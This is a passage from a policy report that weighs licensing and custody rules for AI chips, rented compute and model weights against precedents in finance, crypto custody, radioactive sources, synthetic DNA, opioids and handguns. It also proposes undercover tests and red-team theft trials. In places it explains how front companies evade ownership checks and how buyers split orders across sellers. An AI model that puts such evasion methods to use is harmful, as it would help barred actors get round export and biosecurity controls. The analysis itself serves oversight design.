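They make bad customers harder to recognise. If they reduced the share of bad customers that the check caught from 90% to 30%, the provider with 200 customers would expect to catch 0.6 of its two bad ones, while still flagging about two good ones. Standard ownership rules can leave a company's owners unnamed. Under the 25% rule for US banks, for example, a company with five equal shareholders does not have to name any of them as owners.

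They also give a barred buyer more than one chance. If each front has a 10% chance of passing the check, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65%:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

In practice, the results of checks on a buyer's front companies would not be independent. A provider that exposed one front might find the others through a shared address or bank account, but a method of hiding ownership that worked once would probably work again. Large purchases would also be harder to complete through fronts. If a buyer that wanted 10,000 chips ordered 500 through each of 20 fronts, and each order had a 10% chance of succeeding, it could expect to get only 1,000 chips.

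A front can be one of the largest customers. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) quotes CNN's account of how Megaspeed grew from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's biggest chip buyers within three years. Nvidia had opportunities to notice Megaspeed, whether or not Megaspeed was acting for someone else. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* quotes an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client. A seller can know a customer well and still not know who uses the chips, especially if the customer's business is renting them out.

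Having few customers therefore helps most when the provider rents directly to the final user, with no reseller in between.

### How to test compute providers

Undercover tests of compute providers would be the most direct way to learn whether their checks find the real customer. Researchers or a regulator could set up real companies and have each ask several providers to rent 1,000 H100s. Some companies would have an easily identified owner, while others would hide the owner behind a nominee or several layers of companies. The testers would assign companies to providers at random, as in the bank experiment, and record whether each provider asked for the owner's identity, found the right person, and reported or refused the suspicious orders.

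The test should also include honest but unusual customers, such as a foreign start-up with complicated ownership. Otherwise, a provider could get a perfect score by refusing everyone, and the test would not measure the harm that de-risking does to lawful customers.

These tests would need to go further than sending an email. Renting 1,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs $1.44 million a month, and a provider might do its most serious checks only when the customer was ready to sign. A regulator could fund the deposits and stop each test before any computing began. It could also authorise the deception, which would be legally risky for independent researchers. For their bank experiment, Findley and colleagues used real companies and true statements, partly because lying to a bank can be a crime.

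The number of large providers limits how precise the results could be. If testers approached 20 providers five times each and the providers found the hidden owner in 90 of the 100 tests, the margin of error would be roughly 6 percentage points if the tests were independent. The true margin would be wider, because tests of the same provider would not be fully independent, but the results could still distinguish a 90% success rate from a 50% one. A regulator could also compare licensed providers with unlicensed ones, or test the same firms before and after a licence requirement began.

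Undercover tests would not show whether chips stay where their buyers said they would. Inspectors could measure this by choosing 1,000 exported chips at random from sales records and trying to locate them. If they found all but 20, the estimated loss rate would be 2%, give or take about one percentage point. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Nvidia plans to require buyers outside the United States to use software that locates AI servers, which could make such a survey cheaper. Inspectors would still need to visit some sites to check the software's results, and to see the data centres' customer records to find out who was using the chips.

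## Whether custodians keep assets safe

Custodians of other assets have stolen what they held, lost access to it or let thieves take it. Proposals to place model weights with a custodian nevertheless assume that it would protect them better than their owner does. The record is longest for securities, for which US regulators have made custody rules since 1962. Crypto-assets are a closer comparison with weights because control depends on a secret string of data, the private key, and whoever has it can move the asset.

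### Madoff's missing shares

Bernard Madoff's New York firm was both an investment adviser and a broker-dealer. It claimed to buy shares with clients' money and hold them for the clients, but it bought almost none. It sent clients statements of invented trades and paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. Because the same firm managed the money and reported what was in the accounts, clients had no second record to compare with their statements.

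According to *Investment Advisers* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, thousands of investors lost more than $50 billion when Madoff's firm collapsed in December 2008. Most of that was profit Madoff had invented, and clients' cash losses were closer to $20 billion.

The Depository Trust Company keeps central, independent records of which financial firms hold which American shares, and these could have exposed Madoff. He gave SEC investigators his account number there in 2006 and expected them to call and discover that the trades were missing, but the fraud continued for two more years. Benefits Canada quotes the SEC's inspector general, who found that the investigators never checked the trades with any independent party.

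In December 2009 the SEC tightened its custody rule. Most advisers already had to use a qualified custodian, but that custodian could be the adviser's own firm. The SEC required custodians to send statements directly to clients, and advisers who also sent their own statements had to urge clients to compare the two. It also made many more advisers undergo a yearly surprise examination, in which an independent accountant chooses the date and verifies that the assets are in the right account and the right amount. The SEC had relaxed this requirement in 2003, partly because a fraud could continue for months between examinations.

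Advisers that hold client assets themselves, or leave them with a related company, must also obtain an internal-control report. An accountant tests the custodian's procedures and confirms that its records match those of an unrelated custodian, such as the Depository Trust Company. The 2006 investigators had omitted this comparison.

The SEC considered banning related custodians but decided against it because many small investors use one firm for both advice and brokerage. Kaswell argues in *Congress and the SEC Should Enhance the Regulation of Investment Advisers* that the SEC should have gone further, since Madoff would have needed many more accomplices if an unrelated company had held the assets. Kaswell also doubts that an audit would stop a clever fraudster. Madoff's auditor was a tiny firm whose only active accountant later pleaded guilty to fraud.

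### Losses since 2009

The checks are fairly cheap. InvestmentNews' *Most SEC-registered advisers not subject to surprise exams* says the 12 advisers in GAO's sample paid $3,500 to $31,000 for a surprise examination, while internal-control reports cost $25,000 to $500,000.

It is much less clear whether the checks have reduced losses. GAO studied the cost of the checks but did not measure how much theft they prevented. It found that 4,446 advisers had custody of client assets in April 2013, and that 1,321 of them underwent surprise examinations. Many of the others could have their financial statements audited instead.

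Some advisers did not follow the rule. The SEC reviewed recent examinations that had found significant deficiencies, and about a third of those firms had custody problems (Journal of Accountancy, 2013). Some did not realise that being able to write cheques for a client, for instance, gave them custody. According to the SEC, others missed their surprise examinations or kept clients' assets in the same account as their own. In July 2013 the SEC required broker-dealers with custody to file a yearly compliance report and a quarterly report on their custody practices (Day Pitney, *Preventing Another Madoff*, 2013).

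No fraud by a US investment adviser appears to have approached Madoff's in size since then, but frauds that large are rare. If one happened on average every 30 years, the chance of seeing none between 2010 and 2026 would be about 58% even if the new rules had no effect:

(29/30)^16 ≈ 0.58

The SEC (2010) acknowledged that no set of rules could prevent every fraud, but it expected its changes to deter some and expose others sooner.

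Madoff's case is a reason not to let a developer use its own subsidiary as custodian of its model weights. It also suggests that an inspector should get information from someone other than the custodian, which would be difficult because there is no central register of who has a copy of a model.

### Four failures in crypto-assets

Large crypto custodians and exchanges have failed for different reasons:

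| Company | When it came to light | Approximate loss | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuadrigaCX | Early 2019 | C$169 million | The chief executive controlled customers' assets alone and misused them |
| FTX | November 2022 | $8 billion | An affiliated trading firm used customers' assets |
| Prime Trust | June 2023 | $83 million | The company could not open an old wallet, and spent customers' cash to cover the gap |
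| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Hackers tricked the people who approved transfers |

When Gerald Cotten, chief executive of the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, died in December 2018, he had already lost or spent most of the customers' money, according to *QuadrigaCX*, a review by Ontario Securities Commission staff. Many people had assumed that the money was lost because only he had the keys. The review's findings have not been tested in court.

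Cotten had run the company alone since 2016. He opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that did not exist and traded against his own customers. This accounted for about C$115 million of the shortfall. He lost another C$28 million by trading customers' assets on other exchanges.

A second person with a veto over transfers could have stopped Cotten from sending assets to those exchanges. The veto might not have stopped the larger loss, which began with false entries in the company's own records. Someone would have had to compare what the company owed its customers with what it held to detect those entries. QuadrigaCX had not registered with any securities regulator, so no regulator was requiring it to make that comparison.

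The misuse at FTX involved a second company, the trading firm Alameda Research. Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both. In a report quoted by The Block, the managers who took over after the collapse said that FTX's software let Alameda withdraw practically unlimited amounts regardless of its balance. A later report, which Huang and Pettigrove summarise, says FTX had mixed customers' deposits with company money since it opened. By then, the new managers had recovered about $7 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

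FTX had auditors. The court-appointed examiner's *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) covers them, along with the group's law firms, banks and other professional advisers. In September 2024 the auditing firm Prager Metis settled SEC charges that it had misrepresented its FTX audits as meeting professional standards. Separate customer accounts would have made Alameda's borrowing easier to detect, but only if a competent auditor had compared the balances with what customers were owed.

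An AI custodian could face the same conflict of interest if it belonged to a company that also developed models. The company's researchers might study a competitor's weights or use them to train their own model. FTX's customers discovered the shortfall when too many of them asked for their money at once, but a developer could not detect copying by withdrawing its weights, because the original file would still be intact.

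### A licensed trust company that lost access

Prime Trust is the most relevant failure for proposals to license custodians, because it was a Nevada trust company under state supervision. In 2018 it created a wallet to hold the keys to crypto-assets. It later moved its customers' assets to a system run by another company, Fireblocks, and marked the wallet inactive. Fortune (2023) reports that new managers started using the old wallet again in January 2021. By about December, the company could no longer open it.

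Prime Trust's customers had been sending assets to a wallet that nobody could open, and the staff found out when a customer asked to withdraw a large amount of ether, a cryptocurrency, according to Blockworks' *Prime Core fell victim to mismanagement, felt ‘ripple effect’ from crypto winter*. The company then reportedly used customers' money to buy replacements. The Deep Dive's *Prime Trust To Be Put Into Receivership, Disclosed To Have Lost Access* reports that the company ended up owing more than $85 million in cash but had about $2.9 million, while its crypto-assets nearly matched what it owed in crypto. A check of the crypto-assets alone would have missed most of the shortfall.

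Nevada's regulator ordered Prime Trust to stop taking deposits on 21 June 2023, about 18 months after the company lost access. Williams (2023), in *Nevada Financial Institutions Division Statement Regarding Prime Trust LLC*, says the regulator had been monitoring the company's solvency ahead of a possible sale or merger. The regulator concluded that Prime Trust had failed to safeguard assets and breached its duties to clients.

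Dividing control of the old wallet among several signers did not prevent the loss. The risk of losing a key depends partly on how the custodian divides it. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing a share in a given year and the losses are independent. If three holders must all contribute, the chance of losing the key is about 6%. If any three of five are enough, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000. A custodian also needs to practise recovering the key, because an untested backup may not work.

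The bankruptcy also tested whether customers can reclaim assets they never gave up. The bankruptcy plan's administrator asked the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware to treat the currency Prime Trust held as the company's property, and several customers objected (*In re Prime Core Technologies Inc*). Law360 reports that the judge sided with the administrator in July 2025, in a dispute over whether the assets had become too mixed to separate. Trade associations were still contesting the treatment of customers' crypto-assets a year later, according to SIFMA's *Prime Core Technologies, Inc* (2026). An AI custodian should therefore keep each owner's chips or encrypted files clearly identified, not just promise in a contract that the owner retains title.

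Bloomberg Government's *Crypto’s Fortress Trust to Cease-and-Desist in Nevada (Correct)* (2025) reports that another Nevada trust company, Fortress Trust, was similarly unable to meet withdrawals or produce records reconciling its accounts in October 2025. The next month, a court appointed a receiver to take control of its assets and file an inventory within 45 days (Nevada Financial Institutions Division (2025)). The two failures show that a trust licence is weak evidence of competence unless the regulator checks the assets and the keys, but they are not enough to establish how often licensed custodians lose assets or whether owners who keep their own keys do better.

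### The Bybit theft

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, required several people to approve transfers from the wallet that held much of its ether. On 21 February 2025 they approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Hackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page the approvers used. The page showed the expected transfer, but the instruction the approvers signed gave the hackers control of the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea five days later.

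Requiring several approvals helps most when the approvers' mistakes are independent. If three people each had an independent 10% chance of missing a false instruction, all three would miss it only once in 1,000 attempts. At Bybit, the approvers relied on the same altered page, so one attack deceived them all.

Five institutions that each held a share of a key to model weights could make the same mistake if they all reviewed requests with one supplier's software. Hackers who altered that software could make a request from their own machine appear to come from an approved hospital server. The institutions would be safer if they checked the hardware's signed evidence with software from different suppliers, on separate computers.

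When thieves stole ether from Bybit, anyone could see the transfer on the public blockchain, although nobody could reverse it. Copying model weights would leave no such public record, so the custodian itself would have to detect the intrusion, for example by noticing an unusually large flow of data out of its building.

### Current US custody rules

The SEC has moved towards giving investment advisers more choice of custodian. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal to extend the custody rule from clients' funds and securities to nearly all their assets, including crypto-assets.

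On 30 September 2025, SEC staff wrote that they would not recommend action against advisers who kept crypto-assets with certain state trust companies. An adviser must check each year that the state has authorised the company to hold crypto-assets and that the company has written procedures for protecting private keys. It must also review the company's audited accounts and an internal-control report. The custody agreement must keep customers' assets separate and prohibit the company from lending or pledging them without consent. The SEC's October 2026 proposal would replace this staff position with a formal rule.

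These conditions address several of the weaknesses at FTX and Prime Trust. An accountant who tested whether Prime Trust could open its wallets might have found the problem well before the regulator acted. But an adviser reviews the documents only once a year, and a report on last year's controls would not reveal a new attack like the one on Bybit.

Brennan and Stolkin argue that advisers should also be free to hold crypto-assets without a qualified custodian. Under their plan, several signers would have to approve each transfer, and advisers could monitor balances continuously on the blockchain instead of waiting for an auditor. Signers would carry out authorised instructions unless they saw clear evidence of fraud. The Bybit case points to a risk in this plan, because Bybit's wallet also required several approvals and the false instruction looked legitimate. Brennan and Stolkin acknowledge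 that these products vary in quality, and leave it to advisers to choose suppliers carefully.

Some crypto companies have sought federal supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, conditionally approved five national trust banks on 12 December 2025. Circle and Ripple would open new ones, while BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos would convert their state trust companies. The OCC gave more conditional approvals in early 2026, including one to Bridge, owned by the payments firm Stripe. An applicant must meet the OCC's conditions before it can operate as a national bank.

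A federal charter brings regular examinations by a national regulator, the OCC, but has not yet been shown to result in fewer losses than a state licence. Anchorage Digital became the first federally chartered crypto bank in 2021 and received an OCC order in 2022 over weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering controls. The OCC lifted the order in August 2025. Because the order concerned customer checks rather than missing assets, it provides little evidence about the bank's ability to protect keys.

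### Measuring a custodian of weights

To compare a custodian with a developer, a regulator would need to judge both by the same standard. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) offers one. It defines five security levels according to the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers | Typical resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days and up to $1,000 |
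| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

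A custodian that kept financial records well might still reach only level 2 or 3. According to the study, level 5 was unattainable at the time and would require help from national security agencies. If North Korean hackers can defeat a crypto exchange's security, a custodian of valuable weights should expect attackers at level 4 or above.

To show that a custodian reduces the risk of theft, it would be necessary but not sufficient to show that its security level is higher than the developer's. Even a safer custodian adds to the total risk if the developer also keeps a readable copy. If thieves had a 5% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and an independent 1% chance of stealing them from the custodian, the combined risk of theft would be nearly 6%. It would fall to 1% only if the developer deleted its copy and ran the model on the custodian's machines.

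Regulators could test these risks directly. They could place a worthless file of realistic size with several developers and custodians, then hire teams to try to steal it using the resources in RAND's table. If 29 independent attempts against custodians all failed, the regulator could be about 95% confident that attackers of that kind succeed less than 10% of the time:

0.9^29 ≈ 0.05

A test of 29 attempts could cost up to $29 million at level 3. At level 4 it could cost $290 million, which is probably too much for a routine test. A regulator could reduce the cost by giving each team an employee's password at the start and testing whether the remaining defences held. At level 5 the regulator would have to rely more on inspecting the design and on intelligence agencies' knowledge of how states attack.

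The tests should also cover the failures that crypto custodians have experienced. Inspectors could ask a custodian, without warning, to recover a key from its backups. They could send the approvers a request that looks normal on their usual screen but names unapproved software, and record how many sign it. They could authorize one employee to try to copy the file, to see whether the custodian notices.

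To compare custodians with developers, a regulator would need years of incident reports from both, including attempted thefts and the number of models each firm held. Without that number, a custodian that lost one of 100 models could look no safer than a developer that lost its only one. Even complete reporting would miss thefts that the victims never discovered, so investigators would also have to look for stolen weights on criminal markets and in models released by competitors.

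## Whether licences keep dangerous goods from the wrong buyers

Financial custody mainly protects owners, whereas governments license the sale of dangerous goods to protect everyone else. Radioactive material, synthetic DNA, opioids and handguns are therefore closer comparisons for compute and model weights than anything in finance.

Undercover buyers have tested the controls on radioactive material and DNA. These tests show what sellers and regulators do, but not how much harm a licence prevents. The opioid evidence comes mostly from investigations and legal settlements. Only the handgun studies measure harm, by comparing deaths before and after a state changed its law.

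### Radioactive sources

Hospitals and industrial companies use small sealed capsules of radioactive material, for example to treat cancer or find flaws in metal welds. A terrorist could use the same material in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives. An American buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the states that regulate this material themselves. An international system sorts quantities of the material into five categories by how dangerous they are. Category 1 is the most dangerous, and category 3 is the least dangerous that could still permanently injure someone.

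GAO, Congress's audit office, has tested these controls three times. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) reports that a company that existed only on paper received a genuine NRC licence about four weeks after applying, without a visit from NRC. Two suppliers then agreed to sell the company more than its licence allowed, and one offered twice as many machines as the company had requested, with a volume discount. One supplier's representative said his firm did not check customers' licences with NRC. The investigators also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when an examiner said she would inspect their premises.

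The NRC suspended its licensing programme when it learned of the results, and later told examiners to visit unknown applicants before granting a licence. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a second test, with three invented companies. Officials who visited two of them refused to license them. The official handling the third accepted the company's assurances and granted the licence. Sellers then agreed to fill that company's orders, which were each in category 3 but together reached category 2.

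Across the two tests, regulators granted two of five applications. A visit, or the prospect of one, ended the other three. Five applications are too few for a reliable failure rate, but they suggest that visits help when the official asks hard questions.

The third test concerned sellers. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American vendors shipped category 3 material to shell companies without valid licences. The investigators refused both deliveries, and the material was returned. A foreign vendor contacted the state regulator, which recognised the licence as false and alerted the FBI. US rules did not require the vendor to check the licence, and it lost the sale because it did.

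A seller of category 1 or 2 material must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through NRC's online system. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* puts these transfers at about 11,000 a year. For category 3 material, the seller may rely on a copy of the licence. GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities, so it did not test the stricter check.

NRC staff proposed extending the stricter check to category 3, but NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that two of the four commissioners opposed this. One, David Wright, argued that the change would burden thousands of licence holders without improving safety, and saw no evidence of a threat that would justify it (Wright (2024), in *Response Sheet*). The commission could not reach a decision, and NRC dropped the rule in April 2024. The commission had also split two to two in 2009, over whether to track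 category 3 material centrally. As of March 2026, GAO had seen no further action on the licence check, and NRC had postponed work on making licences harder to forge.

NRC and GAO disagree about how much harm category 3 material can do. NRC considers only prompt deaths and immediate injuries from radiation, which are unlikely at this level. GAO also counts the effects of evacuation and contamination, and it cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that cost $156 million although it involved less than a category 3 quantity. Regulators of compute would similarly disagree about which harms justify checking a customer.

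### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial providers. Many providers screen these orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. If the sequence matches, staff ask whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Several large providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on a common procedure.

In a test reported in 2024, researchers told law enforcement of their plans and ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 providers, 36 of which shipped them. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* reports that 24 of the 25 providers outside the consortium shipped fragments, so 12 of its 13 members must have done so too, and membership made no visible difference. Eight providers sent more fragments even after law enforcement had reportedly discussed the results with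 them.

In the test, the providers' voluntary checks rarely stopped orders they should have questioned. Each provider saw only its own order and had no way to know that others were supplying the rest. Selling the fragments was legal, and the test does not show that the customer could have made a working virus.

Unlike a buyer of radioactive material, the customer had no licence to show. Esvelt (2024), a biologist who worked on the test, told a Senate committee that providers do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

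Providers also have to pay for the checks. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that human review became harder to afford as the price of DNA fell. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper check, in which software alone would compare orders with a continually updated list of dangerous sequences. They withdrew the proposal within months, after critics said it was weaker than what many companies already did. Pressure from within the industry kept the standard from falling, although the later test suggests that it was still too low.

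American screening rules remain unsettled. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from providers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised or replacement framework with stronger enforcement, which was still pending in March 2026, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would require private companies to screen, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

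The European Union is considering compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a US screening requirement would reach well beyond the United States because American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign providers would want to keep selling to them. US export controls on chips depend on similar leverage, but it comes from sellers rather than buyers.

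### Prescription opioids

American drug distributors, which supply pharmacies, need a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to handle opioids, and the DEA can suspend or revoke it. For decades, DEA rules have required distributors to look for suspicious orders and report them. An order is suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or very different from the pharmacy's normal pattern. Egan and Heim's proposal would give compute providers much the same duty.

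Many drug distributors did not report suspicious orders. In January 2017 McKesson, one of the largest, agreed to pay $150 million to settle allegations that it had failed to do so. According to the Justice Department, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. The company had already paid $13.25 million in 2008 over similar allegations.

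A House of Representatives committee reported in 2018 that distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills in about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, a West Virginia town of about 2,900 people. That is more than 7,000 pills per resident. The pharmacies also served people from elsewhere, but comparing the orders with the town's size would have given a distributor reason to ask questions.

The pharmacies were registered with the DEA, so checking their registration would not have stopped the sales. The warning sign was the quantity of opioids they bought. The DEA could see this because distributors reported their opioid sales to a central database, but a distributor could not see what its competitors sold to the same pharmacy. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the DEA had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis. The DEA's national database of suspicious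 orders held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, because most had sent their reports to local offices.

The distributors replied that they were filling orders from registered pharmacies for drugs that licensed doctors had prescribed, and that the DEA itself had raised the limits on opioid production. A federal judge accepted much of this defence in a West Virginia case in 2022, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2025.

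A 2018 law requires the DEA to tell distributors how much of a drug a pharmacy is buying from all its suppliers combined, without naming the suppliers. In 2022 the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing, and to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their shipment data. By then opioid prescribing had been falling for a decade and illegally made fentanyl was causing most overdose deaths, so it is hard to tell whether better reporting has saved lives.

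### Handgun permits

Some American states require a permit to buy a handgun. The buyer usually applies to the police or another public authority, which runs a background check and may require fingerprints or safety training. Dealers may sell handguns only to permit holders.

Connecticut adopted a law in 1995 requiring a permit to buy a handgun. Kara Rudolph and colleagues estimated in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2015 that the law had reduced gun homicides by 40% over its first ten years. They found no similar fall in homicides without guns, which makes a general drop in violence a less likely explanation.

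They could not observe Connecticut without the law, so they used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened. It combines other states into a mixture that matches Connecticut's homicide rate before the law, then compares the two afterwards. Suppose Connecticut had 4 gun homicides per 100,000 people before the law, while state A had 3 and state B had 6. A mixture of two-thirds A and one-third B would match it:

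⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 6 = 4

If A's rate later stayed at 3 and B's fell to 4.5, the mixture would predict 3.5 for Connecticut. An actual rate of 2.1 would be 40% below that.

Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007, which provides a test in the other direction. Daniel Webster and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the repeal raised gun homicides by about a quarter, and again found no similar change in other homicides. A growing share of the crime guns that police recovered also came originally from Missouri dealers, as one would expect if the permits had made it harder for criminals to get guns through local dealers.

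Later estimates point in the same direction but differ in size. In 2020 Alexander McCourt and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier studies, extended the data to 2017. They estimated that Connecticut's law had reduced gun homicides by 28% and that Missouri's repeal had increased them by 47%. They found no such benefit in two states that required broader background checks without a permit. A 2018 study of large urban counties found a smaller reduction from permit laws, roughly 10–15%.

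Critics have good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Rhode Island made up most of the mixture of states used as a comparison for Connecticut, and it is so small that a few extra killings can noticeably change its homicide rate. The usual test of chance is also weak because only one state adopted the law. Researchers repeat the calculation for states that made no such change, but even if Connecticut's fall were the largest among 40 states, that would happen by luck 1 time in 40.

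When their permit laws changed, Connecticut also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21, and Missouri also expanded the right to use deadly force in self-defence. The 47% estimate may be too high because homicides in St Louis rose sharply after 2014, perhaps for reasons unrelated to permits. Much of this research comes from one group at Johns Hopkins University, and RAND's review of American gun research does not give the evidence on permits its highest rating.

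The two states are still the best evidence among these cases that a licence can prevent harm, because deaths fell when one adopted a permit and rose when the other repealed its own. The evidence does not show whether the permits kept guns from dangerous people or the extra trouble led fewer people of every kind to buy one. If the second explanation accounts for much of the effect, a licence for compute might reduce misuse mainly by reducing overall use.

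### What the cases imply for compute

The cases differ on several features that a government could choose when designing a compute licence:

| Goods | Sellers | Seller profits from saying yes | Licence checked with the issuer | Purchases added up across sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive material, categories 1 and 2 | Specialist vendors and other licence holders | Yes | Yes | Yes, by NRC |
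| Radioactive material, category 3 | Specialist vendors and other licence holders | Yes | Not required | No |
| Synthetic DNA | Dozens of providers | Yes | Buyers have no licence | No |
| Opioids | Many distributors, with three dominant | Yes | Yes, but the licences were genuine | By the DEA, which was slow to act |
| Handguns in Connecticut | Many local dealers | Yes, but a public authority decides first | Yes | Partly, since the state authorises each sale |

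A regulator could get to know every large compute provider because there are few of them, but the opioid case shows that this is not enough. Three distributors dominated that market, and the DEA still failed to make them report suspicious orders. McKesson's 2017 settlement made it stop selling controlled drugs from distribution centres in four states while the rest of its business continued. This is a precedent for banning a cloud company's large AI rentals without stopping its other business.

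In every row of the table, the seller profits from approving the sale, so the table cannot show how sellers would behave without that incentive. The incentive would be large for compute, since a customer that rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour pays about $175 million a year, which is more than McKesson's penalty. The foreign vendor in GAO's third test gave up a sale to check a licence, but it was only one of three vendors. A government could give the decision to someone who does not profit from the sale, as permit laws do for handguns. A customer would get a permit from the regulator before approaching a provider, and the provider would only have to confirm it.

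Confirming permits would take little work. If 20 providers each had 200 very large customers, checking each customer once a year would take 4,000 checks, well below the 11,000 transfers a year for which sellers of radioactive material already check the licence. But a permit is reliable only if the issuer has investigated the applicant properly, as GAO showed when it obtained genuine licences for invented companies. An examiner could learn a good deal by visiting a company that planned to install 10,000 chips, since it would need a building and a large power supply. A visit would help less with a company that planned to rent them, because an honest start-up might have only a small office, so the examiner would have to look at its staff, funding and earlier work instead.

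The opioid pharmacies had valid registrations and still bought far too much, so a compute permit should also state a maximum quantity. A company with a permit for 10,000 chips that rented 6,000 from one provider could rent only 4,000 more from other providers. NRC officials told GAO that they could not fully automate a similar calculation because radioactive-material licences are so complicated. A permit that limited only the number of chips would be easier to check by computer.

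Someone would also have to keep the running total across providers. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse to look for related DNA orders at different companies, but no US rule requires one. A few thousand large compute orders a year would fit in a simple register. The DEA's register of opioid sales was not enough on its own, so a compute regulator would also need a duty to act on its register and enough staff to do it.

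## Whether compute and weights can be held like other assets

Custody and licensing rules developed around assets such as shares and radioactive sources. A bank can hold shares for decades and return the same shares, and a hospital's radioactive source stays where inspectors last saw it unless someone removes it. AI chips are much like these assets, but computing power and model weights are not.

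| Asset | Copyable? | Divisible? | Loses value quickly? | Visible in use? | Recallable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in a bank | No, the bank's ledger shows who has it | Yes | Usually slowly, through inflation | The bank sees each payment | Sometimes, if the bank acts before the money moves on |
| Securities | No, a register records who owns them | Yes, down to single shares | Varies | Custodians see transfers | Often, by correcting the register |
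| Crypto-assets | The key is, but the asset is not | Yes | Prices swing widely | Anyone can see most transfers, but not always who made them | Rarely |
| Radioactive material | No | Yes, and small amounts add up | Over months or decades, depending on the material | Detectors work at short range | Yes, if someone finds it |
| AI chips | No, only a few factories can make them | Yes, but linked chips can do more | Over several years | Partly, from power use and bills | Yes, if someone finds them |
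| Model weights | Yes, exactly and almost for free | The file is, but running the model takes all of it | Yes, but the danger lasts longer | Only to whoever runs the model | No |

Chips are most like radioactive material, since both are physical and inspectors can count them, but chips may be easier to control at the source. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This advantage may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of how ready 20 ways of controlling AI hardware are, warns that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for such controls is getting shorter.

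Weights look most like crypto-assets, because a thief only needs to copy some data. But a thief who copies a crypto key still has to move the asset, which the owner can see, and an owner who suspects the key has been copied can move the asset to a new key first. Changing the key on the owner's file doesn't help once someone has copied readable weights, because the thief already has everything.

Weights also lose commercial value faster than they lose the ability to do harm. Customers may abandon a model within a year for a better one, but if it could help someone find software flaws before, it still can. It becomes less dangerous only as defenders make progress, for example by fixing those flaws.

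### Renting compute

Compute has no row in the table because nobody can hold it. A chip-hour exists only while the chip is running, and an unused hour is lost. Renting compute is more like buying electricity than leaving shares with a custodian, because the provider has nothing to keep in the customer's name or return later.

The provider can stop delivery at any moment without finding or seizing anything, but it cannot undo what the customer has already computed. Training software regularly saves copies of the unfinished weights, which the customer can usually download. If the provider in the earlier chip-hour example cut off its customer at the 80% warning, the customer could keep a model that had completed most of its training. Because the gains from training tend to shrink as a run goes on, that model might be nearly as capable as the finished one. A customer running an existing model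 would keep every answer it had received.

### Adding up a customer's compute

Ansari considers billing records ready to use now, but notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers and leave out companies that own their chips. Developers can also spread some work over several smaller sites, so separate limits on each site will miss some of that work.

Adding up a customer's compute requires a common unit, because providers rent out different chips. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, can serve this purpose. Suppose one customer rents from three providers. Going by the TPP figures in the law firm Sheppard's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the customer's total would exceed the November 2026 limit of 12 million, although no provider would see even half of that:

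| Provider | Chips rented | TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 Nvidia H100s | 4.75 million | 40% |
| B | 120 Nvidia B200s | 4.32 million | 36% |
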